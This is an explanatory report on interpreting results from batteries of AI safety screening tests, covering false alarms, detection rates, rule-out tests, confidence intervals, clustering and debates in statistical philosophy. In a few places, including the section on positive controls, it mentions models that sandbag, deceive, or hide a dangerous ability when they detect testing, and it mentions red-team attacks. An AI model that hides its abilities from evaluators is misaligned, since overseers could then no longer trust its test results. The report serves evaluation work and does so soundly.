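# Interpreting single results when a laboratory runs many screening evaluations

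## What a battery of screening tests is and what its errors are

Before an AI laboratory releases a new large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, its staff screen the model for possible problems. Some tests measure how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. Others measure whether it can do something dangerous, such as write a program that breaks into other people's computers. Still others check for deception or for actions outside the limits a user has set. A *battery* is the whole set of screening tests that a laboratory runs on one release candidate.

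Each test in a battery uses a sample of the model's behavior, so its result varies by chance. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in fifty over the long run may give six harmful answers on one set of 400 prompts and eleven on the next, even though it has not changed. A test can therefore raise a warning about a model that is fine or fail to flag one that has a problem. A laboratory that ran a single test could treat such an error as bad luck, but one that runs dozens or hundreds should expect some errors. The people who decide on the release then have to judge whether a given warning is an error.

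### What a laboratory tests, and why the tests are many

Laboratories usually publish their test results in a system card, a long document that comes out with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for one model under stricter and looser safeguards, runs past 200 pages. Its table of contents alone takes up five. Anthropic sorts the evaluations into seven areas:

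| Area | Some of the tests in it |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks) | Experts trying to get help with chemical and biological weapons; virology tasks; design of RNA sequences; measures of how far the model speeds up AI research |
| Cyber | Four tests of finding or exploiting software flaws; attacks on the model's safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests; benign requests on sensitive subjects; child safety; self-harm; disordered eating; political bias; elections |
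| Agentic safety (the model acting on a computer) | Misuse of coding agents; influence campaigns; instructions hidden in material the model reads |
| Alignment | An automated audit of behavior; false statements of fact; covert side tasks; deliberate underperformance on tests |
| Model welfare | Interviews with the model about its circumstances; its preferences between tasks |
| Capabilities | Software engineering, mathematics, office work, healthcare, life sciences |

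Not all of this is screening, since a good mathematics score is mostly a selling point and the welfare interviews serve another purpose. But the rows that do screen for hazards cover many more tests than they list. For single harmful requests, Anthropic uses prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. It runs them in two settings, once on the model alone and once with the standing instructions the model receives on the claude.ai website. A parallel set of benign requests covers the same areas and languages, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but be useless. Anthropic publishes one overall rate for each setting, but breaking that rate down by area and language gives 112 figures, any of which can stand out by chance.

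Testing more than one version of the model multiplies the count again. Training produces a series of snapshots, and Anthropic ran its biological and chemical tests on several of them. Outside testers add their own results.

A shorter list of tests would be easier to read but would leave more unexamined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that capabilities are broad and depend on context, and that developers often discover unexpected behavior only after release. Its example is a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. A test of bomb-making requests in seven languages would have missed this. Laboratories therefore have a reason to add a test for each new setting in which a model might misbehave, but every added test is another chance of a misleading result.

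### Flags and passes

A *flag* is a result that counts against release, and a *pass* is a result that does not. The terms are easy to confuse because many tests of dangerous ability look like exams, but a high score on them is a flag. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable. For a multiple-choice virology test with images, the threshold is the average score of human experts, 0.221. OSS-Fuzz, a cyber test, gives 0.2 for crashing a program and 1.0 for taking over its control flow, and Anthropic regards scores above 0.4 as a sign of more serious risk.

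A low score on such a test can also mislead, because a capable model may refuse to answer and so pass the screen. Anthropic found several of its biological tests prone to this, so it took some of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had no safeguards.

When a test flags a model for crossing a danger mark, the laboratory may still release the model if it believes that its safeguards keep the risk low.

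### One test out of forty

Suppose a laboratory runs 40 tests on a release candidate, each with a fixed rule for when to flag the model. One test consists of 400 prompts that ask for harmful help. The laboratory will accept a harm rate of 2%, which means an average of 8 harmful answers on 400 prompts. The rule is to flag the model if it gives 14 or more harmful answers, and the candidate gives 15.

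This example is simpler than real evaluations. For its harmful-request tests, Anthropic reports a rate beside the rates of earlier models, with no threshold that separates a flag from a pass. The example also assumes that someone graded each answer correctly and that one answer does not influence the next.

The *null hypothesis* of a test is the claim that the tester holds to unless the data fit it badly. Here it is that the candidate is acceptable, with a long-run harm rate of no more than 2%. The usual measure of how badly the data fit is the *p-value*. *The ASA Statement on p values*, published by the American Statistical Association in 2016, defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a candidate whose harm rate is exactly 2%, the chance of 15 or more harmful answers in 400 is about 1.6%, so the p-value is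 0.016. (A count of 8, the average for such a candidate, would have a p-value of more than one half.) The calculation assumes that the candidate is acceptable, so the 1.6% can't be the probability that it is.

A *false alarm* is a flag on a model that is acceptable on the property tested, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable models that a test flags in the long run. Statisticians call the error a type I error and its rate alpha. Laboratories and scientists commonly aim for 5%. The test of 400 prompts can't hit 5% exactly because harmful answers come in whole numbers. A rule that flagged at 13 harmful answers would flag a model at the 2% limit 6.2% of the time, and a rule that flags at 14 does so 3.3% of the time. The laboratory picks 14 because it is the lowest count that keeps the rate under 5%. This fits the *MARSSIM Glossary* (2000), part of a US Environmental Protection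 Agency manual for radiation surveys, which defines alpha as the *maximum* probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. For simplicity, the example treats all 40 tests as having a 5% false-alarm rate.

The opposite error is a *missed hazard*, a pass on a model that is not acceptable (a type II error). It happens less often when the hazard is larger. If the candidate's true harm rate were 4.25%, the laboratory would expect 17 harmful answers, and the count would reach 14 about 80% of the time. This percentage is the test's *detection rate*, or power, for a hazard of that size. In the other 20% of runs, the model would give 13 harmful answers or fewer and pass. A model with a 3% harm rate would pass more often than that, and one with a 10% harm rate would almost never pass. The main cause of missed hazards is too little data, as *Inferential Statistics*, a textbook from Kwantlen Polytechnic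 University in Canada, explains for research in general. In the example, each of the 40 tests has an 80% detection rate for the size of hazard its designers had in mind.

At these rates, a candidate that was acceptable on all 40 properties would still produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average, and at least one would be likely. If the candidate had ten real hazards of the stated sizes, the battery would detect eight and miss two on average.

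People in this field use "false positive" for several different things. In the system card, Anthropic mostly uses it for a safeguard that blocks a user's harmless request. Researchers who use one language model to grade another use it for a single answer that the grader wrongly marks as bad. In this report, a "false alarm" is a wrong result for a whole test, such as when a 400-prompt test produces one flag for a model that was fine.

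### Two directions a test can take

In a *flagging test*, such as the test of 400 prompts, the tester presumes that the candidate model is acceptable and flags it only when the data contradict this. In a *rule-out test*, the tester presumes that the hazard is present and clears the model only when the data contradict that.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up a test of the second sort for language models. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance the user has chosen, and rejecting it certifies the model. A type I error now means certifying an unreliable model, and the test holds the rate of this error to a chosen level, such as 5%. A type II error means failing to certify a reliable model. The graders are also language models and make mistakes, so the procedure first estimates their error rates on a small set of answers that humans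 have labeled, then adjusts the threshold to allow for them.

The flagging test can be reversed into a rule-out test, which keeps the 400 prompts and the 2% limit but starts from the presumption that the candidate's harm rate is 2% or more. A model at exactly 2% gives 3 or fewer harmful answers about 4% of the time and 4 or fewer almost 10% of the time, so a rule-out test with a 5% limit on wrong clearances can clear the candidate only at 3 or fewer. A candidate with 8 harmful answers would pass the flagging test comfortably, but the rule-out test would not clear it. Any candidate with 4 to 13 harmful answers would likewise pass the first test and not be cleared by the second, because those counts are compatible with either presumption. Readers therefore learn little from a report that "the model passed" unless they know which test the laboratory ran.

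| | Flagging test | Rule-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The model is acceptable | The hazard is present |
| Rejecting it means | Flag | Clearance |
| Type I error | False alarm | Missed hazard |
| Type II error | Missed hazard | False alarm |
| Rule with 400 prompts and a 2% limit | Flag at 14 or more | Clear at 3 or fewer |

Radiation regulators face the same choice. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), the current edition of the manual mentioned above, has separate tables of decision errors for "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". Surveyors use the manual to show that formerly contaminated sites are, as EPA puts it, ready for release, and an AI laboratory wants to show something similar about a model. According to the EPA Science Advisory Board (2025), a surveyor using Scenario B assumes that the site meets the release criteria until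 the data prove otherwise. Scenario B is therefore a flagging test, and Scenario A is the rule-out test.

The choice matters most when data are scarce. In guidance on materials and equipment, EPA (2015) explains that a survey with too little power holds back more material that meets the release criterion under Scenario A, and lets through more material that does not under Scenario B. The same is true of models. With few prompts, a flagging test misses all but the largest hazards, and a rule-out test fails to clear many acceptable models. With 100 prompts, no result could clear the candidate under the 5% limit, because a model with a harm rate of exactly 2% would give no harmful answers 13% of the time. Even with 400 prompts, a model with a true harm rate of 1%, half of what the laboratory accepts, would be cleared only 43% of the time.

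Rule-out tests put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, which is a good reason to use them when the hazard is grave, but they clear only the kind of behavior they sampled. Four hundred prompts in plain English can rule out a harm rate above 2% for similar prompts, but not for prompts in Morse code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further, judging that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. The 40 tests in the example are all flagging tests, so a pass on any of them means only that the data did not contradict the presumption that the model is acceptable.

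### Two questions about the number 15

The candidate gave 15 harmful answers, so the test flagged it under the rule "flag at 14 or more". The people deciding on the release can use the false-alarm rate and the detection rate to judge how often this rule would mislead them over many models and many runs. Both rates are properties of the rule, so the laboratory could have calculated them before testing the candidate, and they would be the same if the count had been 14 or 40.

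They can also ask what this result shows about this model. The answer depends heavily on whether the count was 15 or 40, and on which harm rates other than the accepted 2% could plausibly have produced it. It is less clear whether the other 39 tests should matter. They affect how many false alarms the laboratory will see from the whole battery, but the candidate gave the same 15 harmful answers to the same 400 prompts whether or not the laboratory also tested its knowledge of virology.

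## Working out what one test can show by itself

The candidate gave 15 harmful answers to 400 prompts in one run of the test. The laboratory wants to know the candidate's long-run harm rate, and many rates could have produced that count. It can calculate the range of plausible rates from these prompts and answers alone.

### The harm rates that fit 15 in 400

The observed rate is 15/400, or 3.75%. Its p-value of 0.016 is the probability of 15 or more harmful answers under the binomial distribution, where each answer has the same chance of being harmful, independently of the others.

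The p-value does not measure how far the candidate is over the limit. With 40,000 prompts instead of 400, an observed harm rate of 2.15% would give the same p-value. A *confidence interval* gives the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. For 15 in 400, the exact 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 6.1%. If the true rate were 2.1%, a count of 15 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 6.1%, a count of 15 or fewer would be equally rare. The candidate's true rate may therefore be barely over the limit or about three times as high.

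The 95% describes the method. If the laboratory repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have.

A flag and a 95% interval can also seem to conflict. A count of 14 flags the candidate, yet its exact interval, 1.9% to 5.8%, includes the acceptable 2%. This happens because the flagging rule allows a 5% error for high counts only, whereas the interval allows 2.5% at each end. A 90% interval, which allows 5% at each end, would match the rule.

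Evaluators often use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The formula takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n prompts. It works badly when harmful answers are rare or prompts are few:

| Result | Bell-curve formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
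|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in 400 | 1.9% to 5.6% | 2.3% to 6.1% | 2.1% to 6.1% |
| 0 in 400 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 1 in 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

The formula's interval for 1 in 20 extends to negative harm rates. For a clean result on 400 prompts, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be exactly zero. For 15 in 400, it includes the 2% limit, which both other methods exclude. The Wilson interval avoids these faults because it calculates the standard error at each possible harm rate rather than only at the observed rate.

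Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than it needs to be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chooses the Wilson interval for pass/fail data. Arawjo warns against using the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate their spread, on fewer than 100 items. The paper's accompanying Python package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

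This advice suits accuracy scores better than harm rates, because Bowyer and colleagues drew their true accuracies evenly from the whole range between 0 and 100%, while harm rates are mostly close to zero. The exact interval has at least its stated coverage at every true rate, so it is the safer choice for claiming that a harm rate lies below some limit. It is slightly wider, but the difference hardly matters for 15 in 400.

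### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose another test in the battery consists of 400 requests for help with making a nerve agent. The laboratory tolerates a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and flags the candidate for even one harmful answer. A model with exactly the tolerated rate would trigger the flag about 4% of the time, and a model with a harm rate of 0.4% would trigger it 80% of the time, so this test has error rates like those of the others. The candidate gives no harmful answers and passes.

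A model with a harm rate of p gives a harmless answer with probability 1 − p, and it gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 400 prompts this is 0.75%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/n gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. (The table above has 0.92% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at its upper end.) The candidate has passed, but the data are compatible with a harm rate 75 times the tolerance.

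Kaur also turns the question round and asks how often a model with a given harm rate would come back clean. Kaur calls this the probability of *false certification*, since a laboratory that took the clean result as proof of safety would be certifying a model that does produce the harm. It is simply (1 − p)^n:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
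|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time. On the largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, the same model would give none 12% of the time. Reducing this chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and almost 30,000 at 1 in 10,000.

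By Kaur's figures, such suites can still detect more common harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. But a few hundred prompts would almost never reveal a harm that occurs in one answer in ten thousand, and a harm that rare could still matter a great deal. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, so the table shows what a suite of a given size could detect, not how harmful any real model is.

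Comparing two models' harm rates takes even more data than putting a limit on one model's rate. This matters for system cards that compare a model's rate only with an earlier model's. Kaur simulated a comparison between models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 400 prompts for each model, the comparison detected the difference only 19% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a laboratory would need about 3,700 prompts for each.

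### Whether the test could have found anything

The formula for a clean result applies only if the test would sometimes flag a dangerous model on these prompts. It might not, because the requests may be badly worded or the grader may fail to recognize a working recipe. A test with either fault would come back clean for every model, and adding more prompts would not help.

A *positive control* checks for this. It is a model that the laboratory already knows has the dangerous ability, and it goes through the same test under the same conditions. Suppose the control gives harmful answers to 60 of the 400 nerve-agent requests. A candidate that behaved like the control would have practically no chance of a clean result, so the candidate's clean result rules out that kind of model. If the control gives only 2 harmful answers, a candidate just like it would get a clean result about 13% of the time.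 Even that figure is uncertain, because 2 in 400 is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.06%, at which most results would be clean. If the control gives no harmful answers, the laboratory learns nothing about the candidate from the test.

For some of its biological tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed. This version shows what the candidate can do when it does not refuse. It is not a positive control, because it does not show whether the test would detect the ability in a model that had it.

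To interpret a result, readers need to know how often the test flags acceptable models as well as dangerous ones, so publishing only the rate for dangerous models is not enough. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign, in which experts try by any means they can to get harmful output from a model. The campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure is good evidence that the model is acceptable. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, it would rarely fail against either kind, and a failure would hardly help to tell them apart. The next section makes this comparison exact with the likelihood ratio.

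The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises laboratories to use appropriate controls and baselines when assessing dangerous capabilities. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never publish how often the test succeeds on them. Even a good control makes the test look more sensitive than it is if the candidate can tell that it is being tested and hides its ability, while the control does not.

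### When 400 answers count for fewer

The binomial calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Test designers often write a prompt and then add paraphrases of it, or sample several answers to the same prompt. A model that complies with one version of a request will often comply with the next. Statisticians call such groups of related answers *clusters*, and a clustered test provides less information than the same number of independent answers would.

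The *design effect* measures the loss. For clusters of m answers each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, answers within a cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every answer in a cluster is the same and the design effect is m. The formula follows from adding up variances: each answer contributes its own variance plus a share ρ of it for each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

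Suppose the 400 prompts in the running example are 40 requests, each in ten wordings, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, and the effective sample size is about 210. With 16 requests in 25 wordings each, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 118.

Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the harm rate vary from one cluster to the next, and advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact interval, because that interval needs a whole number of independent answers. Under the beta-binomial model, a candidate at the 2% limit, tested with 40 families of ten prompts, has about a 6% chance of giving 15 or more harmful answers, up from 1.6%. The rule "flag at 14 or more" would have a false-alarm rate of almost 9% instead of 3.3%, so the flag on the candidate would be much weaker evidence than it first appeared. A clean result would also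 be weaker evidence, since 0 in 400 would be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1.1% instead of 0.75%.

These values of ρ are illustrative, and real ones can be far higher. On benchmarks that Arawjo ran five times with each of six models, the median correlation between repeated answers to the same question was about 0.75. With five answers per prompt, that gives a design effect of 4, so the four extra answers add only as much information as a quarter of one independent prompt. The benchmarks measured correct answers rather than harmful ones, so the figure is only a guide.

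In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated 250 clusters of questions at three strengths of clustering. The correct standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the one that ignores clusters. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 2.1 would cut 400 prompts to the equivalent of about 90. Mandujano Reyes also found that standard software for clustered data, when fitted to weakly clustered yes/no answers, sometimes estimated no clustering and gave the uncorrected result without warning.

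The correction for clustering is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual clustered standard error still produced intervals with the wrong coverage when there was little data, and they prefer Bayesian models that represent the clusters directly. *HiBayES*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a framework of this type for evaluations with several layers of grouping.

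Readers can't make any of these corrections unless the laboratory publishes how it grouped the answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of the 328 prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for 4 in 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%, but that is a rate per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate for the individual responses that users receive. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total. None of the documents gave the correlation within clusters.

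The definition of a trial matters most in red-team campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each message as a trial would make a single failed attack look like strong evidence of safety. To run a second trial, the laboratory has to start again with a different expert or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

### Why scores near a threshold are unstable

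Many thresholds are fixed scores with no allowance for chance. Suppose the laboratory had flagged any candidate whose observed harm rate was above 2%, which means 9 or more harmful answers in 400. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% would trigger the flag 41% of the time. With 4,000 prompts it would do so 47% of the time, so collecting more data moves the chance of a flag closer to 50%.

Jiang and Yang (2026) prove the general result for factories in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. Buyers of manufactured parts often require a score of at least 1.33 on an index of how reliably a process stays within its tolerances. When the true score is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows, because the estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side. More data help when the true score is slightly above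 or below 1.33. The range of true scores with an unstable verdict shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it.

Jiang and Yang then checked how often this happens in practice, using 880 dimensions of real parts, each measured 32 times. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict changed. For most dimensions it almost never did, but for 8% the less common verdict came up in more than a fifth of the resamples. Instability is therefore a problem for the few results near the line, which are the ones people argue about.

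Their remedy is a safety margin. With 32 measurements, a buyer who demanded an observed score of 1.62 would approve a process whose true score is exactly 1.33 only 5% of the time, instead of half the time. The 400-prompt test has a margin too, since the limit is 2% and the flag comes only at 14 harmful answers, or 3.5%. But a margin only changes which models have about an even chance of passing. A model with a true harm rate of 3.5% triggers the flag 54% of the time. In the rule-out version of the test, which clears a model at 3 or fewer harmful answers, models with a true rate of about 0.9% have about an even chance of being cleared. The direction of the margin therefore determines whether borderline models tend to get through or be held back.

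The candidate's count of 15 is one above the line. Even if its true harm rate is the observed 3.75%, the candidate would pass a new run of the test about a third of the time.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe to release, accepts tests for dangerous abilities as strong support for the claim that a model is incapable of a catastrophe only when the developer shows a large margin of safety. The margin is needed because users may later add tools that make the model more capable. Even for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the effect of later additions is hard to rule out. The AI Security Institute likewise holds that confidence in an "inability" argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. A model that scores just under the threshold is therefore a weak pass, even though it gets the same official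 verdict as one that scores near zero.

### Concluding that a dangerous ability is absent

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't, or that it does so less often than some stated rate, takes a rule-out test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out the statistics in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The evaluator chooses a safety threshold for the success rate and runs independent trials. The test is one-sided because only a low count of successes can support the claim that the capability is absent.

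For a threshold of 1% and a 5% limit on wrong clearances, an evaluator needs at least 299 trials to clear a model if none succeeds, and 473 if one does. With so few trials, a model below the threshold may still not be cleared. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would get through 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time, and even a model at 0.1% would not be cleared about a quarter of the time. The power of a rule-out test is the chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. With the minimum number of trials, power is low unless the model's true rate is far below the threshold.

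Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that reported a dangerous capability as absent had too little statistical power at the thresholds their own policy claims implied. The evaluators had run too few trials to support that conclusion, although it may still be correct. They could have avoided this by calculating the power first. The paper also offers a sequential version of the test that can stop early and save trials.

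All of these tests measure an average rate over the kind of prompt in the sample. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, also at ICML) proves that a finite test can estimate such averages. When a test covers several settings, the number of samples needed depends on how much the settings overlap. If they have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. A clean result in English therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed in another language unless there is some reason to think the model behaves similarly in both.

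Prompts in a test may also differ from those that users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

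Claims that a model *never* does something are even harder to support. Wu and colleagues show that, without further knowledge of how a model works, no practical number of questions can in general distinguish a perfect model from one that fails in a few places, because the failures may all be on questions nobody asked.

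## Reading one result: long-run error rates and evidence

The rule "flag at 14 or more" flags a model at the 2% limit 3.3% of the time. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about whether an error rate like this can also measure the strength of evidence from a single result, such as the evidence against a candidate with 15 harmful answers.

### Rules for behavior

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the theory of the two types of error, doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) discusses a group of stars that look close together. An astronomer can calculate that so tight a group would rarely arise by chance, but every exact arrangement of stars is improbable. Neyman and Pearson therefore looked for "rules to govern our behaviour".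 Someone who follows such a rule will reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will reject false ones often enough, without knowing which decisions are right.

"Flag at 14 or more" is a rule of this kind. Neyman and Pearson let the investigator decide how to balance the two errors, and compared this decision to one a court faces. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals.

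They allowed one exception, for questions that a single observation can settle. For example, drawing a black ball from a bag settles whether the bag contains one. A single demonstration of a dangerous ability likewise settles whether the candidate has it. The 15 harmful answers don't fall under this exception, because the laboratory is asking how often the candidate gives them.

Neyman (1957) called "inductive reasoning" a misnomer and preferred the term "inductive behavior". Mayo and Cox (2010) explain that, on this view, a person "decides to infer" a conclusion, and the probability measures the risk of error in doing so.

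Ronald Fisher, who had popularized significance tests, thought this a serious misunderstanding of science. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he complained that others were reinterpreting his tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure". In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items from each batch and accepts or returns the whole batch. The buyer wants few bad batches over a year of deliveries and has no special interest in any one batch, whereas a scientist wants to know what one experiment has shown. Fisher blamed three phrases for the confusion: "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind", and "inductive behavior".

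Pearson and Neyman both replied to Fisher. In *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, Pearson (1955) denied that commercial or Soviet ideas had inspired the theory and wrote that "the original heresy" had been his own. Mayo (1992), a philosopher of statistics, argues that Pearson never held the mechanical accept-or-reject view that critics attack. Neyman (1956) gave Fisher's complaint more support by holding that a probability statement about a random quantity usually stops being valid once the quantity is replaced by a particular value. Before the test, a model at the 2% limit has a 3.3% chance of a flag. Once the count is known to be 15, Neyman's theory assigns no probability to this flag being a false alarm.

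A release process does resemble acceptance sampling. A laboratory tests a series of candidates and ships or holds back each one, so long-run error rates are a sensible basis for choosing the release rule. But Fisher's complaint applies to someone who reads a system card to learn about one model, as most readers do.

Fisher's objection to "repeated sampling", which Rubin's *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?* finds in five of his publications between 1945 and 1960, also raises a practical difficulty. In a summary of the paper, Rubin argues that a long-run error rate has no meaning unless the researcher knows what counts as the same population. For the candidate, the long run might consist of fresh prompts from the same pool or from whatever pool the test designers use next year. The 3.3% is correct for the same pool if the binomial assumptions hold, but nobody can calculate the rate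 for next year's pool without knowing how it will differ.

### Two instruments and a coin toss

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), David Cox describes a case in which the long-run error rate is well defined but gives the wrong answer about the result at hand. A researcher tosses a fair coin to choose between a precise instrument and a poor one, takes one measurement, and knows which instrument took it. The null hypothesis is that the true value is zero, and the researcher wants a 5% false-alarm rate.

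The obvious rule rejects the null hypothesis when the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation of the instrument that took it. Each instrument then has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Cox shows that another rule detects more real effects overall while keeping the average false-alarm rate at 5%. It sets the cutoff at 1.28 standard deviations for the poor instrument, which then gives false alarms 10% of the time, and at 5 for the precise one, which almost never gives them.

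Suppose the true value is one of the poor instrument's standard deviations above zero, which is many of the precise instrument's standard deviations. The precise instrument detects this almost every time under either rule. The poor one detects it 26% of the time under the obvious rule and 39% under Cox's alternative. Averaged over the coin toss, Cox's alternative raises the detection rate from 63% to 69% with no apparent drawback.

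The researcher who has drawn the poor instrument has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Mayo (2025), in *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut*, gives the two instruments variances of 1 and a million, so their standard deviations are 1 and 1,000. A reading of 1,300 has a p-value of about 0.097 on the poor instrument and practically zero on the precise one. The average of the two is 0.048, just under 5%, but the researcher's actual measurement is much less convincing than that. Mayo also tells the story as a joke, in which a woman knows she used a scale that is right half the time but claims 75% accuracy because the coin toss might have given her a perfect scale.

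Cox concludes that the averaging rule is appropriate if the aim is to follow a rule with certain long-run properties, but that someone who wants to know what these data show should calculate error rates for the instrument that took the measurement. Mayo and Cox later called the second conclusion the *weak conditionality principle*. Erich Lehmann, a leading statistician of the Neyman–Pearson school, agreed with it for scientific work but conceded that the average could matter in some acceptance sampling.

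An AI laboratory can make the same mistake even when no coin is tossed. Suppose its battery consisted of 20 small tests with a false-alarm rate of 9.9% each and 20 large ones with a rate of 0.1% each. The average rate would be 5%, and an acceptable candidate would trigger two flags on average, nearly all of them from the small tests. The 5% would describe the battery as a whole accurately, but using it to interpret a single flag would overstate the evidence from a small test and greatly understate the evidence from a large one.

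Readers can use Cox's principle to identify the right test within the battery, but not to decide how to measure the evidence in a count of 15 on that test. Error statisticians, likelihoodists and Bayesians calculate that evidence differently.

### Severity

Error statisticians, who follow Neyman, Pearson and Fisher and want to use error rates as evidence, have tried to adapt those rates to the observed result. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, argue that error rates matter because they help ensure that people infer only claims that have passed a severe test. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, says that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were the claim false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with it.

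A count of 15 harmful answers fits the claim that the candidate's harm rate is above 2%, and lower counts fit it less well. If the claim is false, the true rate is 2% or less, and high counts are most likely at exactly 2%, so that is the case to check. A model with a 2% harm rate gives fewer than 15 harmful answers with probability 0.98, so the claim passes with severity 0.98.

So far, the severity is only 1 minus the p-value of 0.016. It becomes more useful when applied to other claims about the harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 3% gives fewer than 15 harmful answers with probability 0.77, and one with a rate of 4% does so with probability 0.36. The same result is therefore good evidence that the candidate's harm rate exceeds 2%, weak evidence that it exceeds 3%, and no evidence that it exceeds 4%. Spanos uses the term *fallacy of rejection* for treating evidence against a null hypothesis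 as evidence for one particular alternative. A laboratory would commit this fallacy if it reported that a flag "confirmed" a harm rate of 4.25%, the rate at which the evaluation's designers had calculated an 80% chance of detection.

(Spanos's own formula includes the observed count among the results that agree less well, which would raise the three figures to 0.99, 0.85 and 0.46. It makes no difference for continuous measurements, but with counts the strict version follows his verbal definition more closely.)

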